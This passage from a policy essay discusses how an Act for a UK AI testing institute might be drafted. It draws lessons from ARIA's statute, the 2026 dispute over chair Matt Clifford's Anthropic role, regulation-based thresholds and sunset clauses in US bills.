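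A dispute arose in 2026 over Aria's chair, Matt Clifford, who had also written the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Officials learned on 31 July that he planned to work for Anthropic. They decided he could remain chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). The job became public on 2 September, and two days later Onwurah told the government that it created "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. Onwurah said that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

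Ministers let him stay until 6 November while they looked for a successor. ARIA had to report every fortnight on how it was managing the conflict, and could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in that time.

The Act was not really to blame for this. It lets ministers dismiss the chair and make regulations on conflicts of interest, but they had allowed Clifford to stay. A similar conflict would be more serious at an AI testing institute, whose chair could oversee tests of an employer's models. An Act for such an institute would need firm rules on such conflicts, preferably ones that don't exclude everyone who has ever worked for a developer.

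The freedom-of-information exemption is the part of ARIA's Act that an AI institute has least reason to copy. Exemptions already in freedom-of-information law could protect trade secrets, and the public needs some way to check whether the institute is doing its job.

### Other ways to keep a law flexible

Parliament could also put an institute's purpose in an Act and leave the details to regulations. The Tony Blair Institute wanted to handle thresholds, access to models and reporting formats in roughly this way. Its example was computing power, which the EU and Biden both used to decide which models deserved scrutiny, with thresholds that differed by a factor of ten. It expected regulators to need a combination of measures, such as computing power and training cost, and to keep updating them.

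Regulations are faster to change than an Act, but ministers write them, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject them. If an Act is meant to protect the institute from ministers, leaving too much to regulations defeats that purpose. One compromise would be to let ministers adjust technical definitions freely but require a vote in both Houses to change the institute's mission, as is already required to dissolve ARIA.

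End dates are another device, and H.R. 9363 has one after five years. They force legislators to reconsider a body, but its supporters then have to get a new bill passed to keep its legal basis. Drafters also have to make the end dates within a bill match. In the 2024 House bill, the special hiring power would have expired before the section on the centre, and the Future of Life Institute warned that this could leave the centre short of staff.

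Under ARIA's Act, the agency will stay open in 2032 unless someone acts to close it. Parliament could set the same default for an AI institute and require ministers to publish a review every few years, so that legislators would still have a regular occasion to update its tasks.
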